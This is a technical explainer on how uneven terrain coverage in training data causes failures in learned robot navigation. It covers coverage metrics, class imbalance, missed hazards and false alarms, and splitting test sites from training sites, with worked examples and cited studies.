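# Uneven terrain coverage in the data behind learned robot navigation: testing for the failures and reducing them

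## How robots learn to cross ground, and how uneven data misleads them

In learned navigation, a model trained on data, rather than hand-written rules alone, judges the ground ahead or chooses the robot's motion. Off-road vehicles use it on grass, mud and rock, delivery robots on sidewalks, and driverless cars on roads. Much of the work concerns traversability, which is how safely and easily a given robot can cross a given patch of ground.

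Traversability depends on the robot as well as the ground. *FLINT* (2026), a study of camera-based traversability estimation in forest and on gravel, gives the example of a robot that can crush brush. Its logs label brush as passable, and the label stays the same when the data is used for a smaller robot that cannot get through. Speed also matters. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vehicle may get stuck in a ditch at moderate speed but clear it in a controlled jump at higher speed.

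A terrain condition is a combination of ground attributes such as surface, moisture, slope and vegetation. Wet clay on a steep bank is one condition, and dry gravel on flat ground is another. There are many possible conditions, and any real dataset covers them unevenly.

### Two designs

Most off-road navigation systems combine a perception model with a planner. The perception model uses camera images and scans from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, to fill in an overhead grid of the surrounding ground called a cost map. Each cell holds a number for how undesirable it is to cross. The planner then searches the grid for a route whose cells add up to a low total.

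*Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) describes an off-road system of this type. Its route search calculates the cost of each step between neighbouring cells by multiplying the average cost of the two cells by the distance between them. One metre at cost 0.9 therefore counts the same as nine metres at cost 0.1, so the planner will choose a long detour to avoid a high-cost patch. A later stage adjusts the path and speed to reduce the predicted bumping. If the perception model assigns a low cost to a patch of deep mud, nothing in the route search corrects the error. Engineers can at least inspect the map to see which cells were wrong.

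An end-to-end policy maps camera images directly to motion, without a cost map for a separate planner to search. Many such policies learn by imitation, and *CanonNav* (2026), a paper on navigation across different robots, describes research that trains them on demonstrations from many environments and platforms. Others learn by trial and error, guided by a reward. *TADPO* (2026) reports a camera-based policy that learned to drive entirely in simulation and then drove a full-size off-road vehicle with no further training.

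That result is unusual for rough ground. According to *MAMMOTH* (2026), which presents its own off-road policy, most end-to-end methods remain specialised to structured indoor or outdoor settings and often fail off-road. It attributes these failures to a lack of terrain-awareness and a reliance on colour images, which change with the light. When an end-to-end policy drives into a bog, engineers also find it harder to tell whether it misjudged the ground or judged it correctly and still chose badly.

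### Where the training data comes from

Human labels are the most direct source. Annotators mark which pixels of an image show classes such as road, mud or rock, and engineers assign each class a traversal penalty or a rule. Labeling is slow. In *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs*, Karnekar, Mandhane and Ramkumar (2026) recorded more than 105 minutes of driving with a small robot on two building sites. They annotated 506 images from the recordings, using 28 classes. Software proposed the outlines and people corrected them.

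A robot can also label ground by driving over it. Jia and colleagues measure the vehicle's vertical acceleration over a tenth of a second and take its root mean square, a standard measure of vibration strength. They divide this by speed, because shaking on the same ground increases roughly in proportion to speed, and attach the result to the map cell under the vehicle as a bumpiness label. Slip gives a similar signal. One earlier system that they describe defines traction as the speed achieved divided by the speed commanded. Such labels need no annotator, but they cover only ground the robot has driven over.

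Some methods learn from routes that people have driven. For *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 km of GPS tracks from public sources, along with satellite images and aerial LiDAR of about 1,244 km². Their training method treats the ground under a track as passable and everything else as unknown, since a driver may have had no reason to go there. In *TravSUITE*, Triest and Shaban (2026) use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function under which the routes people drove are the best ones.

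Simulation is the only data source in which a robot can roll over at no expense. But it contains only the ground someone has built into it, and the physics of mud or loose sand is hard to model accurately.

Data from real vehicles is biased because people steer around places where they might lose the machine, and more driving of the same sort will not remove that bias. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for De-biasing Motion Estimation from Robotic Observational Data*, list the causes as safety concerns, human preferences, and the limits of the mission and the vehicle. They add that operators generally do not let a robot explore at random in cluttered or unstructured places. The logs therefore contain plenty of evidence about passable ground and very little about ground that would have stopped the robot. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SyNeT*, treat this shortage of failures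 as a main reason why models trained on driving logs struggle to predict unsafe areas.

The same shortage affects imitation policies differently. They are limited to what the expert demonstrations cover, as *NavOL* (2026) notes. Their errors also compound, because a small mistake takes the robot somewhere the expert never went, where the next mistake is more likely.

### Imbalance, coverage gaps and tests that share them

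Coverage is how fully a dataset represents the terrain conditions the robot will meet, including how much data it has for each. It can fall short through imbalance, where a condition is present but rare compared with others, or through a coverage gap, where a condition the robot will meet is absent. Engineers can repeat or reweight rare examples to address an imbalance, but this can't fill a coverage gap because there are no examples of the missing condition to repeat or reweight.

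A gap in the test data can hide the same gap in the training data. Developers commonly collect one body of data and set part of it aside for testing. If the collection included no flooded tracks, the model has learned nothing about them, and the test cannot reveal this.

The construction-site robot comes close to demonstrating that uneven training data causes failures. Karnekar and colleagues trained its camera model only on images from Site 1, where rocky ground was underrepresented. They then hand-picked cases from recordings of both sites and checked whether the whole system, which combines the camera with LiDAR, marked the ground correctly. It was right in all 46 cases from Site 1, none of which involved rocky ground, and in 40 of 51 from Site 2, which was not in the training data. In all 11 failures, the camera model mistook passable rocky ground for debris. The LiDAR readings of those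 patches were correct, but the system lets a confident camera prediction of a hazard override them.

Scarce data is a plausible cause, but loose rock and building debris also look alike, and the paper attributes the failures to both. The researchers chose the cases to test for particular faults, and no robot drove on the results, so 11 in 51 is not an estimate of how often the system would fail in use. The comparison does show that a clean result at the training site did not predict these failures.

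### What an average conceals

Suppose testers sort every run by terrain condition. Let pₖ be the share of runs on condition k, and let rₖ be the failure rate on that condition. The overall failure rate is then

R = Σₖ pₖ rₖ = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

This is the law of total probability applied to terrain, and most problems with average scores follow from it. Suppose a robot makes 98% of its test runs on dry gravel, where it fails 1% of the time, and 2% on flooded track, where it fails 40% of the time. Then R = 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0178, or about 1.8%. A reader who sees only that figure would think the robot is reliable.

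No term in the sum is negative, so pₖrₖ cannot exceed R, and the failure rate rₖ hidden by the average can be at most R/pₖ. For the flooded track, that limit is 0.0178/0.02, or 89%. For any condition whose share is smaller than R, the limit exceeds 100%, so the robot could fail every run in that condition without contradicting the average. When a condition is missing from the test, pₖ is zero and R gives no information about rₖ.

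The shares of terrain conditions also vary by place, and the deployment mix is the set of shares where the robot will work. If the invented robot moves to a river valley where 20% of runs meet flooded track, R becomes 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 8.8%, nearly five times the tested figure, although the robot has not changed. This calculation assumes that each rₖ stays the same in the new place, but flooded track may differ between valleys.

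Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the training examples, so here too each condition counts in proportion to its share of the data. With the shares above, cutting the error on gravel by 0.01 lowers the average by 0.0098, while the error on flooded track would have to fall by 0.49 to lower it as much. Training therefore favours gravel when the model cannot improve on both. Even when it can, it may still do worse on the rare condition, because a few examples show little of that condition's variety. A condition absent from the data has no effect on training, and the model's output there is a by-product of fitting other ground. Jia and colleagues counter part of this problem by weighting each bumpiness label in inverse proportion to its frequency.

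Image-labelling scores are also averages, and Kim and colleagues observe that scoring a whole image dilutes the errors on ground that is not traversable. They measure errors separately inside the obstacles they insert into their test pictures. Karnekar and colleagues' camera model labelled 82.4% of pixels correctly on the building site, but its mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, was 0.579. The overlap was 0.953 for sky and 0.188 for wet mud.

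A run can succeed despite a poor image score. The building-site system correctly blocked wet mud in all seven cases tried, because it needs only some confident cells inside a patch to block it, and most of the labelling error lay along the edges. Any claim about navigation must therefore use an rₖ based on what happened to the robot.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

A perception model can err by passing unsafe ground as safe, which is a missed hazard, or by rejecting safe ground, which is a false alarm. (Papers on traversability use "false negative" for either one, depending on what they count as a positive.)

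Standing water is a hazard that a robot can miss and then drive into. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) notes that a body of water in a mine has no slope or roughness, though a ground vehicle cannot cross it. A model that uses only shape scores the water's cells as smooth and easy to cross, so the planner routes the vehicle through the water instead of over the rough verge. The outcome depends on the water's depth and the firmness of the bottom, which Germann, Mints and Neubert (2025), in *Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation*, count among the factors hidden from view. Karnekar and colleagues found that their LiDAR made the same error on wet mud and freshly ponded concrete.

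Training only on ground that a vehicle has already crossed can lead to the same result. Some methods train a network to reconstruct such ground and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of danger. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that a network that generalises too well also reconstructs impassable ground accurately, so the method rates that ground as easy to cross.

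The best-documented flood case on roads seems to have a different cause. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo driverless car was swept into Salado Creek from a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio. No one was injured. The filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car had detected potentially untraversable water and drove on at reduced speed, so the fault lay in how it responded to the water. The filing gives no cause, and nothing in it points to missing training data.

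False alarms, in which a robot treats passable ground as impassable, sometimes do little harm off-road. In the field tests of *Topological mapping for traversability-aware long-range navigation in off-road terrain* (2024), where a robot planned over a network of linked places, rejecting a passable link mattered little because many neighbouring links remained open. Human operators had to intervene when the robot followed links that the model had wrongly classed as safe. On one route, the system built by Viswanath and colleagues went around lightly wooded corridors that a person would have cut through, and drove 220 m compared with the human driver's 195 m. They connect this caution with a lack of training examples of terrain that is "traversable but unusual".

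When a robot refuses to cross a stretch of ground and has no way around it, the trip ends, and the refusal may cause problems for other people. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street during a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, blocking one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city described spending an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times. Stopping was not clearly the wrong choice, since firefighters rescued two people from cars in flood water that same morning.

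Designers can reduce missed hazards by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. The building-site system blocks a cell as wet mud once the camera model's confidence passes 0.60. A lower threshold would detect more mud but also block more safe ground. Because a single failure rate combines both errors, it doesn't show this trade-off, so testers need to report missed hazards and false alarms separately for each condition.

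Safety here means freedom from harm to people, the robot and its surroundings, including harm the robot causes by stopping in the wrong place. Researchers define fair navigation in several ways. Here, fairness concerns who is affected when robots miss hazards or refuse to cross ground, and especially whether people whose streets, paths or land were left out of the data are affected more.

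## Listing the terrain conditions and measuring what the data leaves out

To find out what a dataset leaves out, engineers first need a list of what it should contain. That list starts from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the makers intend a system to work. The idea comes from automated road driving, where a domain might be motorways in daylight and clear weather. Off-road domains need more detailed descriptions, because a field or a forest track varies in more ways than a motorway.

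### Writing a domain for ground

Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to farm machinery in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*. They sort conditions into four categories: scenery such as soil and slope, environment such as weather and dust, moving objects, and the farm process. The process has its own category because the machine changes the ground as it works. For example, after a cultivator has passed over a stubble field, the machine drives on loose soil in the next pass.

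Each attribute is either restrictive, meaning only the listed values belong to the domain, or permissive, meaning every value belongs unless the writer excludes it. By default, anything the writer does not mention is outside the domain, but mentioning an attribute includes all of its unmentioned details.

Their example is a driverless tractor that loosens soil. The first draft of its domain covers fields anywhere in Europe with any type of soil and stubble up to 15 cm high, as long as no rain, snow or hail is falling. They then wrote short scenarios and compared each one with the draft. A scenario in the foothills of the Austrian Alps showed that the draft allowed slopes where safety would be hard to ensure, so they limited the slope to 10%. A scenario on a snow-covered field led them to exclude snow and frozen ground. After two more scenarios, set in Denmark and Poland, they narrowed the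 region from Europe to Germany because collecting data on every environmental condition in Europe would be too complex. The tractor and its limits are invented, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test how well it works.

A permissive attribute can greatly increase the amount of data needed, and this is easy to miss. The tractor's domain has no limit on soil type, so it includes sand, clay and peat. The tractor has to stop for rain only while it is falling, and the description does not limit soil moisture, so a field soaked an hour earlier is still inside the domain. Engineers who recorded only dry loam would follow the weather rule but leave wet ground and other soil types out of the data.

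The list should also leave out combinations that cannot occur, such as a deep pond on a steep slope. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), a paper on road driving, follows the rule that 100% coverage must be achievable in practice. A list with impossible entries breaks that rule. But engineers need a physical reason to remove an entry. Steep wet mud, for example, may be missing from the logs only because the drivers steered around it.

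### How finely to cut

Slope and moisture are continuous, so a list of conditions has to divide them into levels. The best cutoffs are the points where the robot's behaviour changes, such as the slope at which its wheels begin to slip. These points depend on the robot and the surface.

With too few levels, ground that calls for different behaviour is grouped under one name. *RELLIS-3D Dataset* (Jiang, Osteen and colleagues, 2020) provides off-road images and laser scans that label puddles and deep water separately, because most robots can cross only the puddles. In the paper's tests, one image model's overlap with the true labels was 0.739 for puddles and 0.007 for deep water. A single "water" class would have hidden this difference.

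If each attribute is split into too many levels, most conditions have no data. Eight attributes with three levels each give 3⁸ = 6,561 conditions, and five levels each give 390,625. *Excavating in the Wild* (Hagmanns, Mortimer and colleagues, 2024) presents GOOSE-Ex, a set of 5,000 labelled images and matching laser scans from an excavator and a walking robot. Its labelling scheme has 64 classes, but only 36 were common enough to show separately in a chart of the data. Felske and colleagues limit the number of conditions by starting with coarse levels and adding detail only where a scenario exposes a problem, though they still expect a very large number of test cases.

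Some researchers use the data to set the boundaries between levels. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, used a clustering program to divide each continuous measurement into five levels. This is convenient, but every level then contains some data, so none can turn out to be empty. If the steepest slope in a robot's logs is 12%, the top level will be called "steep" and the lack of data above 12% will not show.

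Every extra attribute also adds labelling work. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) found both human labels and large vision-language models too expensive for labelling road scenes at scale. They instead trained a small model to predict the labels from features that the car's perception software had already computed. Any labelling mistakes carry over into the coverage figures. Off-road, this approach would also fail wherever the perception features are the same for firm and soft mud.

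### Class shares

The simplest measure is the share of labels in each class. If nₖ pixels have label k, the class share is

sₖ = nₖ / Σⱼ nⱼ

In RELLIS-3D, sky, grass, tree and bush make up 94% of labelled pixels. In the laser scans of the same drives, grass, tree and bush make up 80% of labelled points. Lasers cannot detect sky, and these scanned all the way round the robot, so they picked up more of the people walking behind it than the camera did.

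Class shares also vary by setting. Hagmanns and colleagues divide GOOSE-Ex into four settings. The general off-road and industrial setting has the most vegetation. The landfill has more debris, and more sky because of its steep slopes. In the quarry, gravel and rock are the most common classes, and many others are very rare. The construction site has a more even mix. An average over all four settings would hide these differences. Jiang and colleagues note that class shares are quite similar across city datasets, but off-road shares depend heavily on the place.

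There is some evidence that models do worse on rare classes. In RELLIS-3D, the classes with the fewest labels (log, pole, water and building) also had the lowest overlap scores. One image model scored between 0 and 0.095 on them, compared with 0.902 on grass. Jiang and colleagues attributed the poor results mainly to imbalance, but there could be other causes. A pole is so thin that an error of a few pixels removes much of the overlap, however many poles are in the training data. Also, when Jiang and colleagues trained a laser-scan model with sampling that took account of the label distribution, its mIoU rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

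GOOSE-Ex gives similarly mixed evidence. One image model scored 0.438 across the fine classes and zero on some of them. A version trained on broad categories scored 0.636. Merging classes removes the rare ones, but it also makes the task easier, because mistaking one kind of plant for another no longer counts as an error.

A more basic limit of class shares as a measure of terrain is that a pixel labeled "grass" doesn't show whether the grass was wet or on a slope.

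### Counting combinations

Combinatorial coverage comes from software testing, where most faults involve only two, three or four components interacting. It measures how many combinations of attributes a dataset contains. A t-way combination fixes the levels of t attributes, so "wet and steep" is a two-way combination, or pair. Let Uᵗ be the set of possible t-way combinations and Dᵗ the set that appears in dataset D. Then

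CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where the bars mean the number of items in a set. Pairs keep the list manageable. The eight attributes with five levels each gave 390,625 full conditions, but they give only 28 × 25 = 700 pairs.

Take a small example in which the surface is pavement, gravel or mud, the moisture is dry or wet, and the slope is flat or steep. The training data contains five of the twelve conditions:

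- pavement, dry, flat
- pavement, wet, flat
- gravel, dry, flat
- gravel, dry, steep
- mud, wet, flat

Every single value appears at least once, so one-way coverage is 7 out of 7. The pairs show what is missing.

| Attributes | Pairs in the training data | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Surface and moisture | pavement-dry, pavement-wet, gravel-dry, mud-wet | gravel-wet, mud-dry |
| Surface and slope | pavement-flat, gravel-flat, gravel-steep, mud-flat | pavement-steep, mud-steep |
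| Moisture and slope | dry-flat, wet-flat, dry-steep | wet-steep |

Pair coverage is 11/16, or 69%. The data has wet ground and steep ground, but no ground that is both.

Coverage depends on the list of conditions as well as the data. The count of 16 includes dried-out mud as a real surface. If engineers decide that mud is always wet, mud-dry drops out and coverage becomes 11/15, or 73%. If they restrict the robot to flat ground, coverage is 9/11, or 82%. Neither change adds data, but restricting the robot does remove a real risk, provided that it actually stays off slopes.

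Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing one dataset with another instead of with every possible combination. Let T be the target data, from the place where the robot will work, and S the training data. The set-difference coverage is the share of combinations in the target that the training data lacks:

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

Here Tᵗ \ Sᵗ means the combinations that are in T but not in S. A value of 0 means the training data contains every combination in T, so lower is better. Suppose the target set is mud-wet-steep, gravel-wet-flat and pavement-dry-flat. These three conditions contain nine different pairs. If the training data lacks mud-steep, wet-steep and gravel-wet, the set difference is 3/9, or 1/3. Counting full conditions instead of pairs gives 2/3, because the training data contains only pavement-dry-flat.

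Both measures count a combination as covered after a single example. For road scenarios, de Gelder and colleagues instead require n examples and give partial credit below that number. With K combinations, and Nₖ examples of combination k, their formula amounts to

Coverage(n) = (1 / nK) Σₖ min(n, Nₖ)

Because of the cap at n, a surplus of dry gravel cannot make up for a lack of wet mud.

They also check the list by measuring how much of the recorded driving it describes. Their ten types of motorway scenario covered about 75% of the recorded moments, and adding one more, for a car with no vehicle ahead of it, would have brought that to 100%. The same check would work for terrain. If many frames fit no condition on the list, the list is incomplete.

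### Do missing combinations predict errors?

The most detailed evidence comes from handwritten digits. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90°. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether its shape has a closed loop, the ink density, and the image's region on a map that another neural network had learned from the images.

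Images with missing pairs were harder to classify. At a rotation of 45°, the classifier was right on 49% of images whose pairs all appeared in training and on 18% of images with at least one missing pair. But having every pair in training did not ensure accuracy, since at 90° the classifier was right on only 21% of such images.

The set difference for the whole target set was a poor guide to accuracy. Between 15° and 90° of rotation, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, while the share of target pairs missing from training stayed between 5% and 10%. The reverse share, of training pairs missing from the target, rose from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. It tracks the errors much better, but it does not measure what the training data lacks. In the terrain example, a target made up only of dry, flat pavement would lack 8 of the 11 training pairs, even though the training data covers it completely.

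The choice of attributes mattered too. When the researchers left out the learned map, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because rotating a digit hardly changes the other attributes. A terrain list could fail in the same way. If low sun confuses the robot's camera, a list of surfaces, moisture levels and slopes won't show that the data has too few images taken in low sun.

Cody and Freeman looked for a more general pattern in six small datasets on subjects such as wine and breast cancer. They separated the test examples that a classifier got right from those it got wrong, and calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. This share differed between the two groups in nearly every case, but the size of the difference varied greatly between datasets. Metric learning, which transforms the attributes so that different classes lie further apart, increased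 the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons but reduced it in all three on the rice dataset.

Group size could explain part of this result. An accurate classifier makes few mistakes, so the group of misclassified examples is small, and a small group will be missing more of the training combinations regardless of which examples it contains. Cody and Freeman found larger differences where classifiers were more accurate, which is consistent with this explanation.

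More examples of a combination do not reliably help either. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), which uses the set difference to choose which examples to label next, cites an earlier finding that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. But in a pilot study on one open dataset, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that performance could rise or fall when some combinations were much more frequent than others, and that adding data might not remove the effect.

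The test closest to robot navigation involves driving on roads. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) trained a model that plans a car's path on data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. They scored each Boston scene by how often its combination of features, such as an intersection with a vehicle ahead, occurred in the Singapore data, and lowered the score for complex scenes. Scenes with higher scores had smaller errors on average, but the correlations were only between −0.087 and −0.103, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. Braat and colleagues point out that a model can still be right in an unfamiliar scene, and that their nine features may omit things that affect driving.

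On this evidence, a missing combination of terrain conditions is a good reason to collect data or run a test under those conditions. A coverage percentage is not a forecast of the failure rate, and none of these studies tested whether terrain coverage predicts how well an off-road robot performs.

### Comparing the data with the deployment mix

A list of missing combinations takes no account of how often the robot will meet each one. Let qₖ be the share of condition k in the dataset and pₖ its share in the deployment mix. The total variation distance is

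D_TV = ½ Σₖ |qₖ − pₖ|

D_TV is 0 when every condition has the same share in the dataset as in the deployment mix, and 1 when the two have no condition in common. When the invented robot moved to the river valley, the share of flooded track rose from 2% to 20% and the share of dry gravel fell by the same amount, so D_TV = ½ (0.18 + 0.18) = 0.18.

This distance limits how misleading an average can be. If the failure rate on each condition stays the same, the overall rate can change by at most D_TV times the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates. For this robot the limit is 0.18 × (0.40 − 0.01) = 0.07, and its overall rate rose by that much.

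A dataset can have a coverage gap even when the distance is small. If steep wet mud makes up 2% of the deployment mix and the dataset has none, D_TV may be only 0.02. A large distance is not always a fault, because testers may deliberately include extra runs on flooded track to get enough of them. This makes the test set more useful, although less representative.

Engineers rarely know the deployment mix exactly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to include that uncertainty for road vehicles. They begin with a guess yₖ for each share and a weight n₀, which is the number of observations they consider the guess to be worth. After n observations, cₖ of them in condition k, the estimated share is

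p̂ₖ = (n₀yₖ + cₖ) / (n₀ + n)

This is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of shares. The distance is calculated for the smallest and largest reasonable values of n₀ and reported as a range.

Suppose a farm's managers guess that 10% of its tracks flood, and a survey of 20 tracks finds none flooded. The estimated share of flooded tracks is 0.5/25, or 2%, with n₀ = 5, and 2/40, or 5%, with n₀ = 20. Flooded tracks therefore stay in the deployment mix even though the survey found none.

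The method also reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares both sets of shares with their average, mₖ = (qₖ + pₖ)/2:

D_JS = ½ Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ)

A term with a share of zero counts as zero, so the result stays finite when a condition is missing from one side.

The published example reports a D_TV of between 0.001 and 0.005 for 1,600 synthetic scenarios covering 32 road conditions, but this gives little support for its conclusion that the scenarios closely match the deployment mix. The authors deliberately oversampled difficult conditions. Giving urban roads 1.3 times their normal weight should raise their share from 40% to about 46%, which alone puts the scenarios at least 0.06 away from the mix the authors first assumed. The reported distances instead grow almost exactly in line with n₀/(n₀ + 1,600). The formula produces that pattern when the observations representing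 real roads have the same proportions as the scenarios under test, which guarantees a close match.

The paper identifies this kind of overlap between the two sides as a problem for future work. It does not test whether the distance predicts model error.

### Pixels, frames and places

The measures so far all depend on what the engineers count. A pixel count measures the image area each class fills, so a nearby bush can outweigh a whole bog further away. A frame count measures how long the robot spent recording. Neither measures the number of separate places, which matters because mud in one valley may differ from mud in the next.

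*STONE Dataset* (2026) describes 50,878 frames of off-road driving near Seoul, or about 85 minutes at ten frames a second. The frames come from 43 runs, five of which make up the test set of about 7,000 frames. *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) uses 16.3 hours of driving that covers all four seasons, with snow, ice, mud and standing water, but only two sites.

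| Dataset | Amount of data | Driving | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELLIS-3D, from Jiang and colleagues | 6,235 labelled images | 5 drives of about 5 minutes | 3 trails on one campus |
| GOOSE-Ex, from Hagmanns and colleagues | 5,000 labelled images | more than 100 sequences | 4 kinds of setting in Germany |
| *STONE Dataset* | 50,878 frames | 43 runs | 4 kinds of environment near Seoul |
| *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* | 16.3 hours | all four seasons | 2 sites |
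| Viswanath and colleagues | about 1,244 km² of overhead data | 1,130 km of GPS tracks | 299 scenes |

Frames from one run are not independent, because each shows nearly the same ground as the one before. Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per run, and ρ measures how alike frames from the same run are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The runs near Seoul average 1,183 frames. If ρ were as low as 0.1, the 50,878 frames would carry as much information as about 427 independent ones, and if ρ were 1, as much as 43. Using raw frame counts to estimate the deployment mix would therefore make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

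High coverage can also come from very few places. De Gelder and colleagues reached 100% coverage with n = 10 using more than 40,000 km of driving, all of it from six locations on German motorways. One remedy is to let Nₖ in their formula be the number of separate sites with condition k instead of the number of examples, so that two hours of driving through one bog would count once.

The dataset of Viswanath and colleagues has by far the widest coverage in the table. Its 299 scenes include deserts, grasslands, evergreen forests, mines and mountains, and 67.5% of the distance driven lies more than 5 m from the centre line of any mapped road or trail. However, only the GPS tracks are evidence that a vehicle can cross the ground, and a strip 10 m wide along all 1,130 km of them would cover at most 11.3 km², less than 1% of the dataset's total area.

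The researchers also limited the range of places by keeping only regions with satellite images, aerial laser scans, map data and enough GPS tracks. The laser scans come from the US Geological Survey, and the tracks come from people who uploaded their drives to OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project. All 299 scenes therefore leave out ground where nobody drives or where nobody records the drive.

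## Keeping test sites separate from training sites

Neighbouring frames in a recording show almost the same ground. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and records ten frames a second captures one every 10 cm. If engineers pick 20% of the frames at random for testing, both neighbours of a test frame are also test frames only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so 96% of test frames lie within 10 cm of a training frame.

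Some published datasets have frames from the same stretch of driving in both the training and test sets. WoodScape's public images of dirty camera lenses on road cars usually come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) found frames from the same run in both the training and test folders, and split the data again so that each run stayed in one set. Off-road datasets are especially prone to this overlap because they often cover little ground. Backhaus, Luettel and Maehlisch (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation*, point out that RELLIS-3D shows only five scenes, with frames less than a metre apart.

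A test set drawn from the same recordings as the training data, such as one made by a random split, cannot reveal a coverage gap. A random split also makes thin coverage look adequate. If all 500 frames of mud come from one bog, an 80/20 split puts about 400 in training and 100 in the test set, and a high score on those 100 shows only that the model can label that bog.

The size of the error depends on how many test frames have a close match in training. Let a be that share, r_near the failure rate on those frames, and r_new the failure rate at new places. The test reports

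R_test = a r_near + (1 − a) r_new

With a = 0.9, r_near = 2% and r_new = 12%, the measured failure rate is 3%. A robot used only in new places would fail 12% of the time, four times the measured rate.

### Five ways to divide the data

| Split by | What a high score supports | What it leaves open | Data withheld from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | The model fits the recorded places | Every other place | The test frames only |
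| Drive | It copes with a new recording, perhaps in different light | New places, if drives repeat a route | Whole drives |
| Distance | It works on new ground in the same region | Other regions | The test areas and a buffer around them |
| Whole site | It works in at least one new place | Which difference between sites caused any drop | Everything from that site |
| Terrain condition | It copes with one condition that training lacked | Other missing conditions | Every example of that condition |

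Splitting by drive keeps near-identical consecutive frames from appearing in both the training and test sets. *Towards All-Day Perception for Off-Road Driving* (2026) puts 27 of its 35 off-road recordings in training and 8 in the test set for this reason. But different drives can follow the same route. RELLIS-3D has five drives on three trails, so some drives must share a trail. Researchers also choose different drives for testing, which makes scores harder to compare across papers. *Terrain-Enhanced Resolution-aware Refinement Attention for Off-Road Segmentation* (2025) tests on sequence 4, while *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) tests on sequence 1. *BhopalMLS* (Chauhan, Kumar and Lohani, 2026) presents laser scans of streets in Bhopal, India, along eight survey paths. The researchers planned for adjacent paths to overlap,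 so that one scan would fill in what vehicles and buildings hid from another. A test set made by holding out two of those paths may therefore include places that are also in the training data.

A split by distance leaves a gap between training and test areas. *BikeScenes* (2025) divides one continuous laser recording from a bicycle into nine sections. Three long sections supply 2,358 training scans, and two supply 358 test scans. The four corners between them keep the two sets apart. These corners contain 305 scans, 10% of the recording, which the researchers still use for validation, the checks developers make during training.

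How wide the gap should be depends partly on how far the sensors reach. In *GOOSELoc*, Deuser, Mortimer and colleagues (2026) locate a vehicle by matching its view to an aerial photograph. Their laser scanner gets most of its returns from within about 66 m, so scans taken less than about 130 m apart can cover some of the same ground. They divided a band of countryside south of Munich into 1 km squares, assigned each square entirely to training, validation or testing, and split drives at the borders between squares. They used a search to choose the squares for each set so that the sets had a similar mix of seasons and of paved and unpaved ground.

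With this design, neither terrain type has the advantage of familiar places when the two are compared. Given a rough compass heading, one existing method had a median error of 13.8 m on paved ground and 27.0 m on unpaved ground. Deuser and colleagues' method, which combines cameras with the laser scanner, had errors of 12.2 m and 15.4 m. All the data comes from one region, so neither result shows how the methods would do elsewhere.

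A held-out site is one that supplied no training data. In *STONE Dataset*, the test runs and training runs come from different regions. Testing on a held-out site is closer to sending a robot somewhere new, because anything about the place can differ, including things missing from the list of terrain conditions. But in a dataset with two sites, holding one out leaves only one for training, and a single held-out site may be unusually easy or hard. Engineers can hold out each site in turn and train a new model each time, which takes more computing but tests on every site.

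Engineers can create a coverage gap on purpose by removing a terrain condition, such as wet clay, from the training data and then testing on it. If the wet test frames come from tracks that also appear dry in the training data, the model may still benefit from training on the same places, so the strictest test holds out the condition and the site together. Engineers can add the withheld data back to the training set before releasing the robot, but the released model will then differ from the one they tested.

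### Retraining driving models on a geographic split

The most detailed evidence on overlap between training and test sites comes from road driving. NAVSIM is a benchmark built from recorded drives in Singapore, Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas. A model receives the sensor data for one moment and plans the next four seconds of driving. A simulation scores the plan from 0 to 100 for collisions, staying on the drivable area, safe distances, progress and comfort. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero.

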